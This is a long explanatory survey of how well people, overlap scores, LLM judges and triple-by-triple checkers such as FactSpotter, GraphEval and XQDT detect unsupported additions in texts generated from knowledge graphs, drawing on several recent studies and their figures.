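An AI explanation beside the text can lead readers to miss more errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife research. About 30% of the details were wrong. The researchers had deliberately made these errors type-consistent by asking a model for "plausible but incorrect answers", such as Alberta as the location of a Scottish study. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs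 judged about as accurately as people with the full article, and faster. Those who instead saw a language model's explanation of the answer were also fast, but they trusted the answers more and caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation from a more neutral prompt might do less harm.

### Readers who do well

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 engineering students did far better when they judged four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems. Only 2 students missed the error in one of the two wrong solutions, and 4 missed it in the other. The students had taken courses in the subject, knew that their task was to judge, and could work out the answer for themselves. Readers of a narrated graph about private people lack that last advantage, because they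 cannot work out by reasoning whether Keller met Brandt.

Clinicians who know the case often have an advantage in spotting errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed them, and the least experienced left them in. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A curator who has worked on a collection for years may have a similar advantage over most people who read its labels.

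Asking what a text assumes can help readers who lack such knowledge. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance more than asking what would happen if a step changed, without adding mental load. The same question suits narrated graphs. "They met there" assumes that Keller and Brandt attended the university at the same time, and a reader who notices this knows to ask when each of them attended.

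Greater suspicion also leads readers to reject correct text. Deutsch and Oca's students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions but also 21% of the correct ones. Suppose a reader checks a 100-sentence case summary at those rates, and five of the sentences contain an addition. The reader would flag four or five of the additions along with about 20 sound sentences, so roughly four in five flags would be false alarms. The reader would again need the graph to tell which flags were correct.

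## Overlap scores and language-model judges: what they catch and what they miss

Researchers comparing systems over thousands of texts can't check every sentence against its graph by hand, so they rely on automatic scores. Older scores measure how closely a text resembles a reference text. Newer ones come from an LLM judge, a language model that receives the graph and the text and reports any errors.

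### Scores based on reference texts

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference text:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the text's *n*-word sequences that occur in at least one reference, and *B* lowers the score of texts shorter than the references. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

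An example from Priyanka and colleagues shows the main weakness of overlap scores. The graph has one triple, (Austria, language, Austrian German), with three reference sentences: "In Austria, the language is Austrian German", "The language in Austria is Austrian German" and "The spoken language of Austria is Austrian German". GPT-5-mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which is faithful. Suppose another model writes "The official language in Austria is Austrian German". The triple doesn't support the word "official", which models do add when describing this relation. The table shows how many word sequences each sentence shares with the references, counting the full stop as a word.

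| Sequence length | With "official" | Faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 2 words | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 3 words | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 4 words | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The sentence with the addition scores 75 and the faithful paraphrase scores 0. A common smoothing rule for such zeros would raise the paraphrase's score only to about 16.

Additions lower BLEU scores even less in longer texts, because BLEU measures the proportion of word sequences that match the reference. If a museum label repeats its 95-word reference exactly but inserts the clause "where she met Paul Brandt", its score falls only from 100 to about 93, though a curator might consider that clause the worst thing in the label.

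BERTScore penalizes paraphrases less than exact word matching does. It uses a small language model to turn each word into a vector that reflects its context, matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. But an unsupported addition that fits the topic is also similar to the words around it, which reduces the penalty, and averaging reduces it further. On the 2017 WebNLG test set, the six systems that Priyanka and colleagues compared all scored between 0.866 and 0.883.

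PARENT also compares the text with the data. It gives credit for a word sequence that occurs in the reference or that the data appears to support, and it doesn't penalise a text for leaving out reference content that the data lacks. This makes it fairer on datasets whose references go beyond their graphs. In its usual form, however, it measures the data's support for a sequence by matching the words, without checking the relation between them. "Brandt's *Harbour at Dusk*" would earn nearly full credit because the graph contains both the painter and the painting.

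### Six systems under eight scores and two judges

In October 2026, Priyanka and colleagues compared these scores with LLM judges on the same texts. They fine-tuned two of their six systems, T5-large and Google's newer T5-Gemma2, on graph-text pairs. They prompted the other four with an instruction and three worked examples. These were GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemma 4 31B, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra. All six wrote texts for the 2017 and 2020 versions of WebNLG and for DART, a broader collection that includes graphs made from Wikipedia tables. DART also contains the 2017 WebNLG data, so the three datasets are not independent tests.

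The judges were two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Instead of asking for an overall grade, the researchers asked each judge three yes-or-no questions about faithfulness:

1. Does the graph support every fact in the text?
2. Does the text reproduce all names, values and numbers correctly?
3. Does it express all relations without reversing or contradicting them?

Each question came with an example of a violation. The first question's example was the novel "published in English" from the first section, which showed the judges what an unsupported addition looks like. To measure omissions, the researchers asked whether the text described each triple in the graph.

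Overlap scores and language-model judges ranked the systems differently. On the 2017 WebNLG data, T5-large had the highest BLEU (58.6, against 55.5 for Nemotron and 51.9 for GPT-5-mini) and the highest PARENT score. Both judges, however, rated T5-large and T5-Gemma2 the least faithful of the six systems. The reference-based scores correlated strongly with one another (0.62 to 0.92) but weakly with DeepSeek's faithfulness verdicts (0.06 to 0.36).

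The next table gives the percentage of 2017 WebNLG texts that failed at least one faithfulness question. The last two columns use DeepSeek's verdicts.

| System | DeepSeek, all graphs | GLM, all graphs | 1–2 triples | 4–7 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large (fine-tuned) | 17.5 | 12.1 | 8 | 26 |
| T5-Gemma2 (fine-tuned) | 23.2 | 16.4 | 9 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 9.7 | 5.3 | 6 | 13 |
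| GPT-5-mini | 9.2 | 3.4 | 4 | 12 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 8.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 12 |

(The published breakdown by graph size implies a slightly lower overall DeepSeek figure for GPT-5-mini, about 8%.)

Failures rose with graph size for every system. The fine-tuned models had by far the largest increase in percentage points, but GPT-5-mini's rate roughly tripled, close to T5-large's proportional increase. The fine-tuned and prompted models differed more clearly in omissions. The share of texts with a missing triple rose from about 3% to 27% for both fine-tuned models, and from about 1% to between 4% and 6% for the prompted ones. Only 45 of the 1,862 graphs had six or seven triples, so these trends are a poor guide to graphs with 50.

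Failed texts from the fine-tuned models also tended to be worse. Between 32% and 46% of them failed all three questions, compared with 11% to 27% of failed texts from the prompted models.

### What people found in 110 of the graphs

These percentages are reliable only if the judges are accurate. To test the judges, an author of the study read the texts that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra had written for the same 110 graphs, answered the same three questions and recorded any omitted triples. A second author then settled the disputed cases.

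| | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful texts, according to people | 14 | 9 |
| Texts that DeepSeek flagged | 21 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's flags that were right | 11 | 1 |
| Texts that GLM flagged | 14 | 2 |
| GLM's flags that were right | 11 | 0 |

Ten of the T5-large texts contained contradictions or entity corruptions. DeepSeek caught all ten and GLM caught eight. T5-large left out at least one triple in 11 texts. DeepSeek found ten of those and GLM found nine, and both named the same missing triples as the annotator.

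Three of T5-large's unfaithful texts and all nine of Nemotron's contained an addition, and the judges flagged only one of these twelve. (The breakdown doesn't cover T5-large's fourteenth unfaithful text.) Elsewhere in the full test set, the judges did catch some reworded relations, such as "plays for" instead of "club".

A language-model judge can report a plausible error rate while flagging the wrong texts. DeepSeek flagged 8.5% of Nemotron's texts on the full test set, close to the 8.2% of the sample in which people found problems. But in that sample, DeepSeek flagged only one of the nine texts that people considered unfaithful, along with five that they considered fine.

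People also found a smaller difference between the two systems than the judges did. They marked 14 texts from one system as unfaithful and 9 from the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Priyanka and colleagues conclude that the judges' faithfulness scores measure contradictions and corruptions, and that the prompted models are clearly better on those. The scores provide little information about additions.

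The sample is small. Only one addition in twelve was caught, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 38%, and Nemotron's true rate of unfaithful texts could be between roughly 4% and 15%. Nemotron was also the only prompted model that people checked.

The checking procedure also has weaknesses. Only one annotator read every text. The second author reviewed the problems the annotator had found, plus any flag a judge raised on a text the annotator had passed, and could see the judges' explanations while doing so. This may have biased the final labels towards the judges' verdicts, but that would make the judges look better than they were, so it can't explain their poor result on additions. A more serious weakness is that nobody would have rechecked an addition that the annotator and both judges missed. Since the judges flag so few additions, there may well have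 been more than twelve.

The researchers switched off reasoning (the working-out that some models do before they answer) in the judges and the generating models, except GPT-5-mini, which ran at its minimal reasoning setting. Reasoning might have helped both groups. The generating prompt described relations as undirected, but this probably did little harm, since Nemotron received the same prompt and produced no contradictions in the sample. The prompt also asked for the most natural phrasing, which seems more likely to have done harm by encouraging additions, though the researchers didn't test a version without that request.

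### Judges that mark the words

In span annotation, the judge copies out the exact words that are wrong and names the type of error. An editor can then see what to fix, which a verdict on the whole text doesn't show. Span annotation can't record omissions, because there are no words to mark.

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared six models with crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. Both groups marked errors in 1,200 short texts that language models had written from data about weather, phones and football matches. The strongest models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, cost $3.60 per thousand texts, compared with $500 for the crowdworkers.

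But the crowdworkers were a weak standard. The researchers reviewed 108 of the human annotations and judged only 45% fully correct. They judged 49.5% of the models' annotations fully correct, although half of that sample came from a harder task, spotting propaganda techniques in news articles. Some of the models' mistakes were misreadings, such as reporting that the data had no wind speeds when it did. Others were overly strict judgments, such as treating a rounded number as misleading.

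*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) reports results separately for each type of error. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark errors in texts about five kinds of data, including Wikidata triples. One error type was "not checkable", a claim that the data neither confirms nor contradicts, and the prompt gave examples of it. Three of the researchers also marked a subset of 240 texts.

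| | Incorrect facts | "Not checkable" claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the judges on single texts (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Agreement among three people on single texts (Krippendorff's α) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Spans GPT-5.1 marked in the 240 texts | 284 | 80 |
| Spans Gemini 2.5 Pro marked in the 240 texts | 371 | 25 |

Gemini marked more incorrect facts than GPT-5.1 but fewer than a third as many uncheckable claims. These counts don't show which judge was right, since some of GPT-5.1's 80 spans may be false alarms. The two agreement rows use different statistics and different sets of texts, so values can be compared only within a row. People agreed about equally well on both types of error while the judges did not, which suggests that the judges' disagreement over uncheckable claims isn't only because such claims are subjective.

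The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of data. The correlation between the judges on uncheckable claims was 0.75 for texts based on Wikidata triples but only 0.17 for weather forecasts. For the Wikidata texts, it was higher than the correlation on incorrect facts (0.52). The Wikidata inputs average about 120 tokens and the weather inputs more than 3,000, so judges may find additions easier to recognise when there is less data to search. Still, GPT-5.1 marked 20 spans in the Wikidata texts as uncheckable and Gemini marked 9, so at least one of these counts was far from correct.

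### The errors that judges miss in SHAM-Bench

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked hallucinated words. It has 6,461 texts from six tasks, including summaries, translations, biographies and 900 texts based on structured records. GPT-5-mini, with reasoning on, marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 error spans, or 75%. This measure is lenient because any overlap with the human marking counted as a hit.

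Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely.

| Category | Share of missed spans | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | The source supports the words, or they are a modest inference |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | A single case becomes a general rule |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | A restaurant with no recorded ambience becomes "casual" |
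| Misattribution | 7% | A fact about one entity is applied to another |
| Subjective language | 3% | "Cozy" or "friendly" |

The largest category is defined to include modest inferences as well as mistakes by the human annotators, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5-mini's true record is much better than 75%. Many of the additions in narrated graphs are modest inferences. One example is "They met there," inferred from two people attending the same university. Another is the sentence Axelsson and Skantze recorded about the Sultan who replaced her mother.

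No person checked how GPT-5.4 sorted the spans. If language models tend to accept such inferences, GPT-5.4 would accept the same errors that GPT-5-mini missed, and both models' judgments would wrongly count against the annotators. It is unknown how many of the 64% are such errors.

### Do reasoning and stronger judges help?

Reasoning improves error marking overall. On the texts based on structured records, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 0.32 without reasoning to 0.53 with it. Most of the gain was in precision, which rose from 0.27 to 0.51, while recall rose from 0.58 to 0.64. The improvement therefore seems to come more from fewer false alarms than from finding more errors, although recall here isn't simply the share of errors found, because texts without errors also count towards the averages. Huang and Lane don't break the comparison down by error type, so the marking of additions might have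 improved more than this or not at all.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning can also make judges worse. When Kasner and colleagues told Llama 3.3, an older model without built-in reasoning, to think step by step, the number of errors it marked per text fell from 2.4 to 0.8, and its F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.09. It left real errors unmarked whenever it could find an argument in the text's favour. This would be particularly damaging for detecting additions, since there is usually some argument for them. Models with built-in reasoning generally did better than those without it, so the prompting method may be the problem.

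Paying for a more expensive judge made little difference in another comparison. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, where 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source raised scores by about 0.2, while scores differed by only about 0.02 between judges.

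The same experiments suggest that a judge shouldn't receive the reference text along with the graph. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. One possible reason is that a summary leaves out much of what the article supports, so a judge that relies on it will mark correct sentences as wrong. References did help on questions with a single right answer, and describing a graph of three triples may be closer to that task than to summarizing a news article.

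None of these experiments isolates additions to a narrated graph. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both reasoning models, yet they differed widely over uncheckable claims. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues likewise report a weak score for a prompted GPT-5.1 on extra triples. A direct, inexpensive test would be to run a current reasoning model on the 220 texts that people have already checked.

### Why additions are hard for a judge

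Additions are hard to detect partly because a judge, like a curator, has to search the whole graph to show that a claim is an addition, and rule out combinations of triples that together support it. Seven triples form only 21 pairs, but 200 form 19,900. This can't be the main reason the judges missed eleven additions in the WebNLG sample, though, because a model can read such small graphs all at once. The judges probably read the added claims and accepted them.

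They may have done so because the claim was true and agreed with their training data. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in an answer key with wrong ones and asked judges to grade strictly by the key. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Its most common mistake was rejecting answers that matched the key.

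Newer models handled this much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% in its ordinary version, but only from 99.0% to 85.2% in its reasoning version. *Task Matters* (2025), which also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when judging, suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse. It bases this on GPT-5.2's performance on other tasks, so the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence.

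In the answer-key experiment, what the judge had learned in training conflicted with the material it had to follow. But an addition such as Marie Curie's move to Paris conflicts with nothing in the narrated graph, so a judge that learned about the move in training may flag it even less often. This seems likely for WebNLG, whose facts come from Wikipedia, but nobody has shown it. One could test it by planting the same kinds of additions in texts about real and invented people. If judges miss additions because of what they learned in training, they should catch more when the people are invented.

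The other possibility is that the judge finds the inference acceptable. *FACTWASH* (2026), a study of AI assistants that rewrite their notes as stored memories, provides the closest evidence. It looks for rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, for example by dropping a phrase such as "rumor has it". On real rewrites, an LLM judge missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged as misleading. The judge explained that the memory captured the "core fact", so it had checked whether the main claim survived but given too little attention to what had changed around it. Using the larger Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

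A judge that works this way would also pass "Keller and Brandt met at the University of Graz", because the graph shows that both attended it. The judges in the WebNLG study may have worked this way too, which would be easy to check because they gave a short explanation with every verdict. Their explanations for the eleven missed additions should show whether they relied on outside knowledge, accepted an inference or overlooked the claim.

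Requiring a judge to cite evidence can help, but the errors it catches depend on which verdicts need a citation. Kumar and colleagues cut false alarms by about 14% when they numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint. A judge can meet that requirement for a contradiction by citing the triple that conflicts with the text, but an addition has no triple to cite. To catch additions, the judge would have to cite support for every claim it accepts. It could then find a triple for Keller's studies and another for Brandt's, but none for the meeting.

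## Checking the text triple by triple

A single verdict on a whole text can easily miss one added claim. Comparing the graph and the text piece by piece is more precise. The checker can look for each triple in the text, which finds omissions and facts that the text gets wrong. It can also look for triples that support each claim in the text, which finds additions.

Checking the text's claims against the graph is harder to automate than the reverse, because the graph is already a list of triples and a program must first split the text into separate claims. For example, "They met there as students" contains at least two claims, that they met there and that they were students at the time.

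Some automatic methods check only from graph to text. They rate how well the text expresses each triple and take the average:

$$\text{score}(T)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{f\in G}s(f,T)$$

*G* is the set of triples, and *s* is a number from 0 to 1 that rates how well text *T* expresses triple *f*. Suppose a text correctly states all three triples about Anna Keller and Paul Brandt, so it scores 1. If someone inserts "They met there", the score should still be 1, because the graph has no triple about a meeting and so the sum has no term for it. Adding many more invented details would not change the score either, as long as the three facts remained recognisable.

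Most methods in the next four subsections predate 2025 and use models much weaker than current ones, but newer checkers still follow the same basic steps.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used such a model in both directions:

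1. A template turns each triple into a short sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub".
2. To find omissions, the program uses the generated text as the premise and tests each of these sentences as a hypothesis.
3. To find additions, it joins all the sentences into one premise and tests the whole generated text as the hypothesis.

In one example, the graph describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area. The text mentions the riverside but not the pub, and adds that you can bring your kids. The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the riverside fact followed from the text and 0.04 that the pub fact did, so the program reported the pub as omitted. The model gave a probability of only 0.11 that the text followed from the graph, so the program also reported a hallucination.

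The program identifies which triple is missing but not which words were added, because step 3 produces a single result for the whole text. Dušek and Kasner note that they cannot split this step into simpler checks. An editor checking a 300-word wall label would learn that something in it lacks support but would still have to find it.

The templates can also cause errors. One template for nationality, "[subject] was [object]", works for "French" but not for "United States". Varied wording is a larger problem for narration. On expert-labelled samples, the method correctly judged 98% of one system's restaurant descriptions but only 70% of descriptions written by people. Dušek and Kasner left long texts for future work.

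### Questions and answers

*Data-QuestEval* (Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues, 2021) replaces the single verdict with a set of questions. To look for facts the text added, one model writes questions about the text and another tries to answer them from the graph. To look for omissions, the models write questions about the graph and try to answer them from the text. The score depends on how closely each answer matches the expected one.

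One of their graphs records that James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. In a garbled text, he dies in California. The program generated a question about where he died, the answering model found no answer in the graph, and the question scored 0. The unanswered question points an editor to the problem much more directly than a verdict on the whole text would.

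However, the program can find only the additions that it generates questions about. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) warn in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that the result depends on both models and that the approach works best for information stated outright.

A question can also assume that the added claim is true. From "Keller and Brandt met at the University of Graz", a program might generate "Where did Keller and Brandt meet?" The answering model would find the university in both people's triples and answer "University of Graz". That matches the text, so the check would miss the invented meeting. "Did Keller and Brandt meet?" would be a better question, because the graph doesn't contain the answer.

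The training data may add to the problem. There were no existing questions about graphs, so Rebuffel and colleagues generated questions from reference texts and paired them with the matching data. If a reference text goes beyond its data, some of the questions can't be answered from that data, and training on them could teach the model to answer when it should decline. They did not test this, but the method's scores correlated much less with human ratings of meaning on WikiBio (0.18) than on WebNLG (0.74). WikiBio pairs Wikipedia biographies with their fact boxes, and some biographies go beyond the boxes. WikiBio's larger inputs could also explain part of the drop.

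### Classifiers that look for each triple

In *FactSpotter*, Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023) trained a small classifier to decide whether a text expresses a given triple. The positive training examples pair triples with their reference texts. A program creates the negative examples, usually by altering the triple, for instance by replacing Albert Camus with Simone de Beauvoir as the author of *The Myth of Sisyphus*. In about 10% of the negative examples, the program deletes words from the text instead. The classifier was right on 95% to 99% of test pairs made in the same way.

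FactSpotter scores a text by averaging over the graph's triples, as in the formula above, so the score has no term for information that the text adds. Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) make the same criticism in *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*.

Yet FactSpotter's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings for additions, which judged whether a text described only the relations in the data. This is probably because the figure compares the average scores of the systems in the 2020 WebNLG challenge. Systems that added a lot also tended to omit and distort a lot. The human ratings for additions had correlations of 0.93 with those for coverage and 0.97 with those for correctness. A score that measures only omissions and distortions can therefore rank systems correctly on additions without detecting any, so a high correlation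 with human ratings is weak evidence that a method can find the added claims in a particular text.

### Turning the text back into a graph

A program can check generated text by extracting triples from it and checking each one as a separate claim. *GraphEval*, by Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), does this in two stages. First, a language model finds the entities in the text, works out which expressions refer to the same entity, and lists the relations between entities. An entailment model then compares each triple with the source. If the probability of a hallucination is above 0.5 for any triple, the program flags the text and returns that triple.

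Resolving references matters for narration because a sentence like "they met there" is too vague to confirm or reject on its own. Resolving "they" gives the triple (Anna Keller, met, Paul Brandt), a definite claim that the graph lacks.

If a text is flagged whenever any one of its triples fails, false alarms become more likely as texts get longer. At about eight words per fact, a 300-word label contains about 40 claims. If the entailment model wrongly flags 2% of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, a faithful label has a 55% chance of being flagged. The list of flagged triples is therefore more useful than the overall verdict. Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on news summaries that averaged at most 63 words, so its performance on long texts is unknown.

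*KEA Explain*, by Haskins and Adams (2025), compares whole graphs instead of single triples. It turns the text into one graph and compares it with another from either Wikidata or a source document. It scores their similarity with a graph kernel, which counts the local patterns they share. If the score falls below a threshold, the program looks for the differences, and a language model writes an explanation that contrasts the false claim with the recorded fact.

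Haskins and Adams chose this approach because comparing graphs triple by triple ignores their wider structure. But a threshold on overall similarity can miss individual errors. If a case summary correctly states 100 triples and invents one connection, its graph will be almost identical to the source graph. The similarity may then stay above the threshold, and the step that looks for differences would not run. When the source is a knowledge graph, it is already in triples, so a program could skip the threshold and list the differences every time.

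Both methods can check only what the extraction captures. Malin and colleagues note that extracted facts can be incomplete and that the approach struggles with implicit knowledge. A program might extract only two facts from the sentence about the Sultan who replaced her mother, that she replaced her mother and that she was Sultan. The graph supports both triples, so the added claim about succession would pass the check.

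### How XQDT scores a text

XQDT, which Efimov-Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, combines both directions in one model. The model reads the graph and the text and writes out a list of triples with labels. It labels each triple in the graph correct, incorrect or omitted. For each claim in the text that has no triple, it writes a new one and labels it extra. Two formulas then turn the counts into scores:

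$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{extra}+\text{incorrect}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{omitted}+\text{incorrect}}$$

Precision is the share of what the text states that is right, and recall is the share of the graph that the text states correctly. The Marie Curie text from the first section has three correct triples, one incorrect (Krakow), one omitted (her death year) and two extra (Paris and Pierre):

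$$\text{precision}=\frac{3}{3+2+1}=0.50\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{3}{3+1+1}=0.60$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.55. Krakow lowers both precision and recall, the missing death year lowers only recall, and the additions of Paris and Pierre lower only precision. Without those additions, precision would rise to 0.75 and recall would stay at 0.60. A method that only checks whether the graph's triples appear in the text would rate the two versions the same.

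Counting the joint discovery of radium as a third addition would lower precision to 0.43. Precision also penalizes permitted background. A label that correctly states five triples and adds 15 true background facts would score 0.25, even if the museum had asked for those facts.

### How XQDT makes its training errors

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues needed many labelled errors. They started with matching graphs and texts, mostly from WebNLG and partly from E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions. A program then created mismatches by changing the graph or joining two texts, without rewriting any sentence.

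| Label | How the program creates the error |
|---|---|
| Omitted | It adds related triples to the graph that the text does not express |
| Extra | It removes triples from the graph, or joins two related texts and keeps only one of their graphs |
| Incorrect | It changes one element of a triple in the graph, or swaps subject and object |

For example, one text mentions that the soup ajoblanco contains almond, which belongs to the order Rosales. The program deletes the triple about Rosales, so that part of the text becomes an extra claim. The researchers checked 180 of these examples by hand and found the intended error valid in 94%. Of the 60 meant to contain an extra claim, 11 also had another, unlabeled mismatch.

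This method produces many examples with little effort, but its extra claims differ from the additions that models usually make. Each extra claim expresses a complete triple that somebody had deliberately put into words. Most of the additions that Axelsson and Skantze listed came from the way a text joined two facts, as in "survived by". Deleting a triple never produces this kind of error, so XQDT may learn to find added facts more easily than added connections.

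### What the detection scores measure

The previous section mentioned GPT-5.1's weak score on extra triples. The table compares the F1 scores of GPT-5.1 and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3 family at detecting artificial errors in WebNLG data. GPT-5.1 had only a prompt with instructions and a few examples.

| | GPT-5.1, exact match | Llama 8B, exact match | GPT-5.1, similarity | Llama 8B, similarity |
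|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra | 18.0 | 82.2 | 72.8 | 94.4 |
| Omitted | 81.7 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 97.2 |
| Incorrect | 78.1 | 95.6 | 79.5 | 97.4 |

Exact matching can undercount the additions a model finds, because it requires the same subject, relation and object as the answer key. For an omission, the model can copy all three from the graph, but for an addition it has to compose the triple itself. Suppose a text adds that Linden Press was in Vienna, and the key has (Linden Press, headquarters, Vienna). A model that writes (Linden Press, located in, Vienna) has found the addition but gets no credit. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1 seems able to find omissions but almost unable to find additions when judged by exact match. Llama had learned WebNLG's usual relation names in training, whereas GPT-5.1 had little chance to learn them from the prompt.

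The similarity score gives partial credit for triples that are close in meaning. It reduces the gap on extra triples from 64 points to 22, so about two thirds of the apparent difference comes from how the triples are worded. But it is probably too generous, because two triples about the same press can be similar while making different claims. GPT-5.1's true score for finding extra triples is likely between 18 and 73, and probably nearer 73.

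Another experiment supports this explanation. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on WebNLG and tested it on the restaurant descriptions. Its exact-match score for extra triples was 27.7, compared with 97.5 when the model was also trained on restaurant data. The WebNLG-only model still scored 80.7 when scored by similarity. It had often found the right content but written it in WebNLG's style.

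Some of the fine-tuned models' remaining lead may come from training on the same kinds of artificial error used in the test. Qwen3 14B scored slightly higher than Qwen3 8B on the artificial WebNLG errors (91.7 against 90.9, averaged over the three types), but its precision scores correlated much less strongly with human ratings in one of the tests below (0.60 against 0.89). Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn patterns specific to the artificial errors.

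### XQDT against human annotation

The fine-tuned model has a much smaller lead, and sometimes none, on texts that were not deliberately mismatched. The table uses Qwen3 8B, the version Efimov-Zhang and colleagues chose for their later experiments. A dash means they did not report a result.

| Test | XQDT (Qwen3 8B) | Prompted GPT-5.1 | Entailment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with precision ratings, Soto Martinez and colleagues' texts (correlation) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
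| Agreement with precision ratings, WebNLG 2020 texts (correlation) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Finding individual errors in KELM (F1) | 68.9 | 68.1 | – |
| Finding restaurant texts with an addition (F1) | 23.3 | – | 31.8 |

The highest correlations come from a set of only 50 graph-text pairs in English. Soto Martinez and colleagues chose texts that vary widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. On the ordinary outputs from the 2020 challenge, the three methods have nearly the same correlations.

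KELM is a large collection of sentences that a T5 model wrote from Wikidata triples. Three of the researchers checked the errors that XQDT reported in 60 KELM graph-text pairs and added any it had missed. GPT-5.1 found more of the errors than XQDT (86.5% against 74.1%) but also raised more false alarms, so their F1 scores were almost the same.

XQDT found 87.5% of the extra content in KELM (its recall), but about four in ten of its reports were wrong (a precision of 58.3%). Its recall was much higher than that of the judges in the previous section, which caught one addition in twelve, though the texts and procedures differ too much for a direct comparison. The annotators saw XQDT's list before looking for missed errors, so they may have overlooked some of the errors it missed.

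False alarms made up 74% of XQDT's mistakes on KELM. In one text, the model flagged the harmless wording "located in the Division of Farrer" because the relation in the graph has a longer, more formal name. The model also missed real errors. One graph records that the writer Max Frisch received the Heinrich Heine Prize, and the model reported no error in a text that said he was nominated for it.

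Results were least encouraging on the restaurant texts. The old entailment method did better than XQDT, helped by hand-written templates that gave it an advantage on such a narrow subject, but its F1 was only 31.8. Prompted Gemma 3 27B caught 93% of the texts that people had marked as containing an addition, but fewer than 4% of its flags were right, because it flagged nearly every text.

The human labels are also poor. Crowdworkers barely agreed on which texts contained an addition, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers who annotated KELM reached 0.57 when checking reported errors and 0.65 when adding missed ones. They had detailed instructions, but they also knew the subject far better than crowdworkers would, so the instructions may not explain their higher agreement.

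### A comparison of 29 metrics

Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, tested 29 ways of comparing a graph with its text without a reference text, from simple word overlap to language-model judges. They compared the scores with human ratings of 100 texts from WebNLG 2017 and 100 new texts about people and cities. The models could not have seen the new texts in training.

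On the WebNLG texts, the best method averaged the ratings of three language models and correlated with the human ratings at 0.635. On the new texts, the best was BLEURT, a small model trained to imitate human ratings, at 0.733. The two methods account for about 40% and 54% of the variation in human ratings, which are the squares of the correlations. Huidrom and colleagues conclude that word overlap and other older measures are unsuitable for this task.

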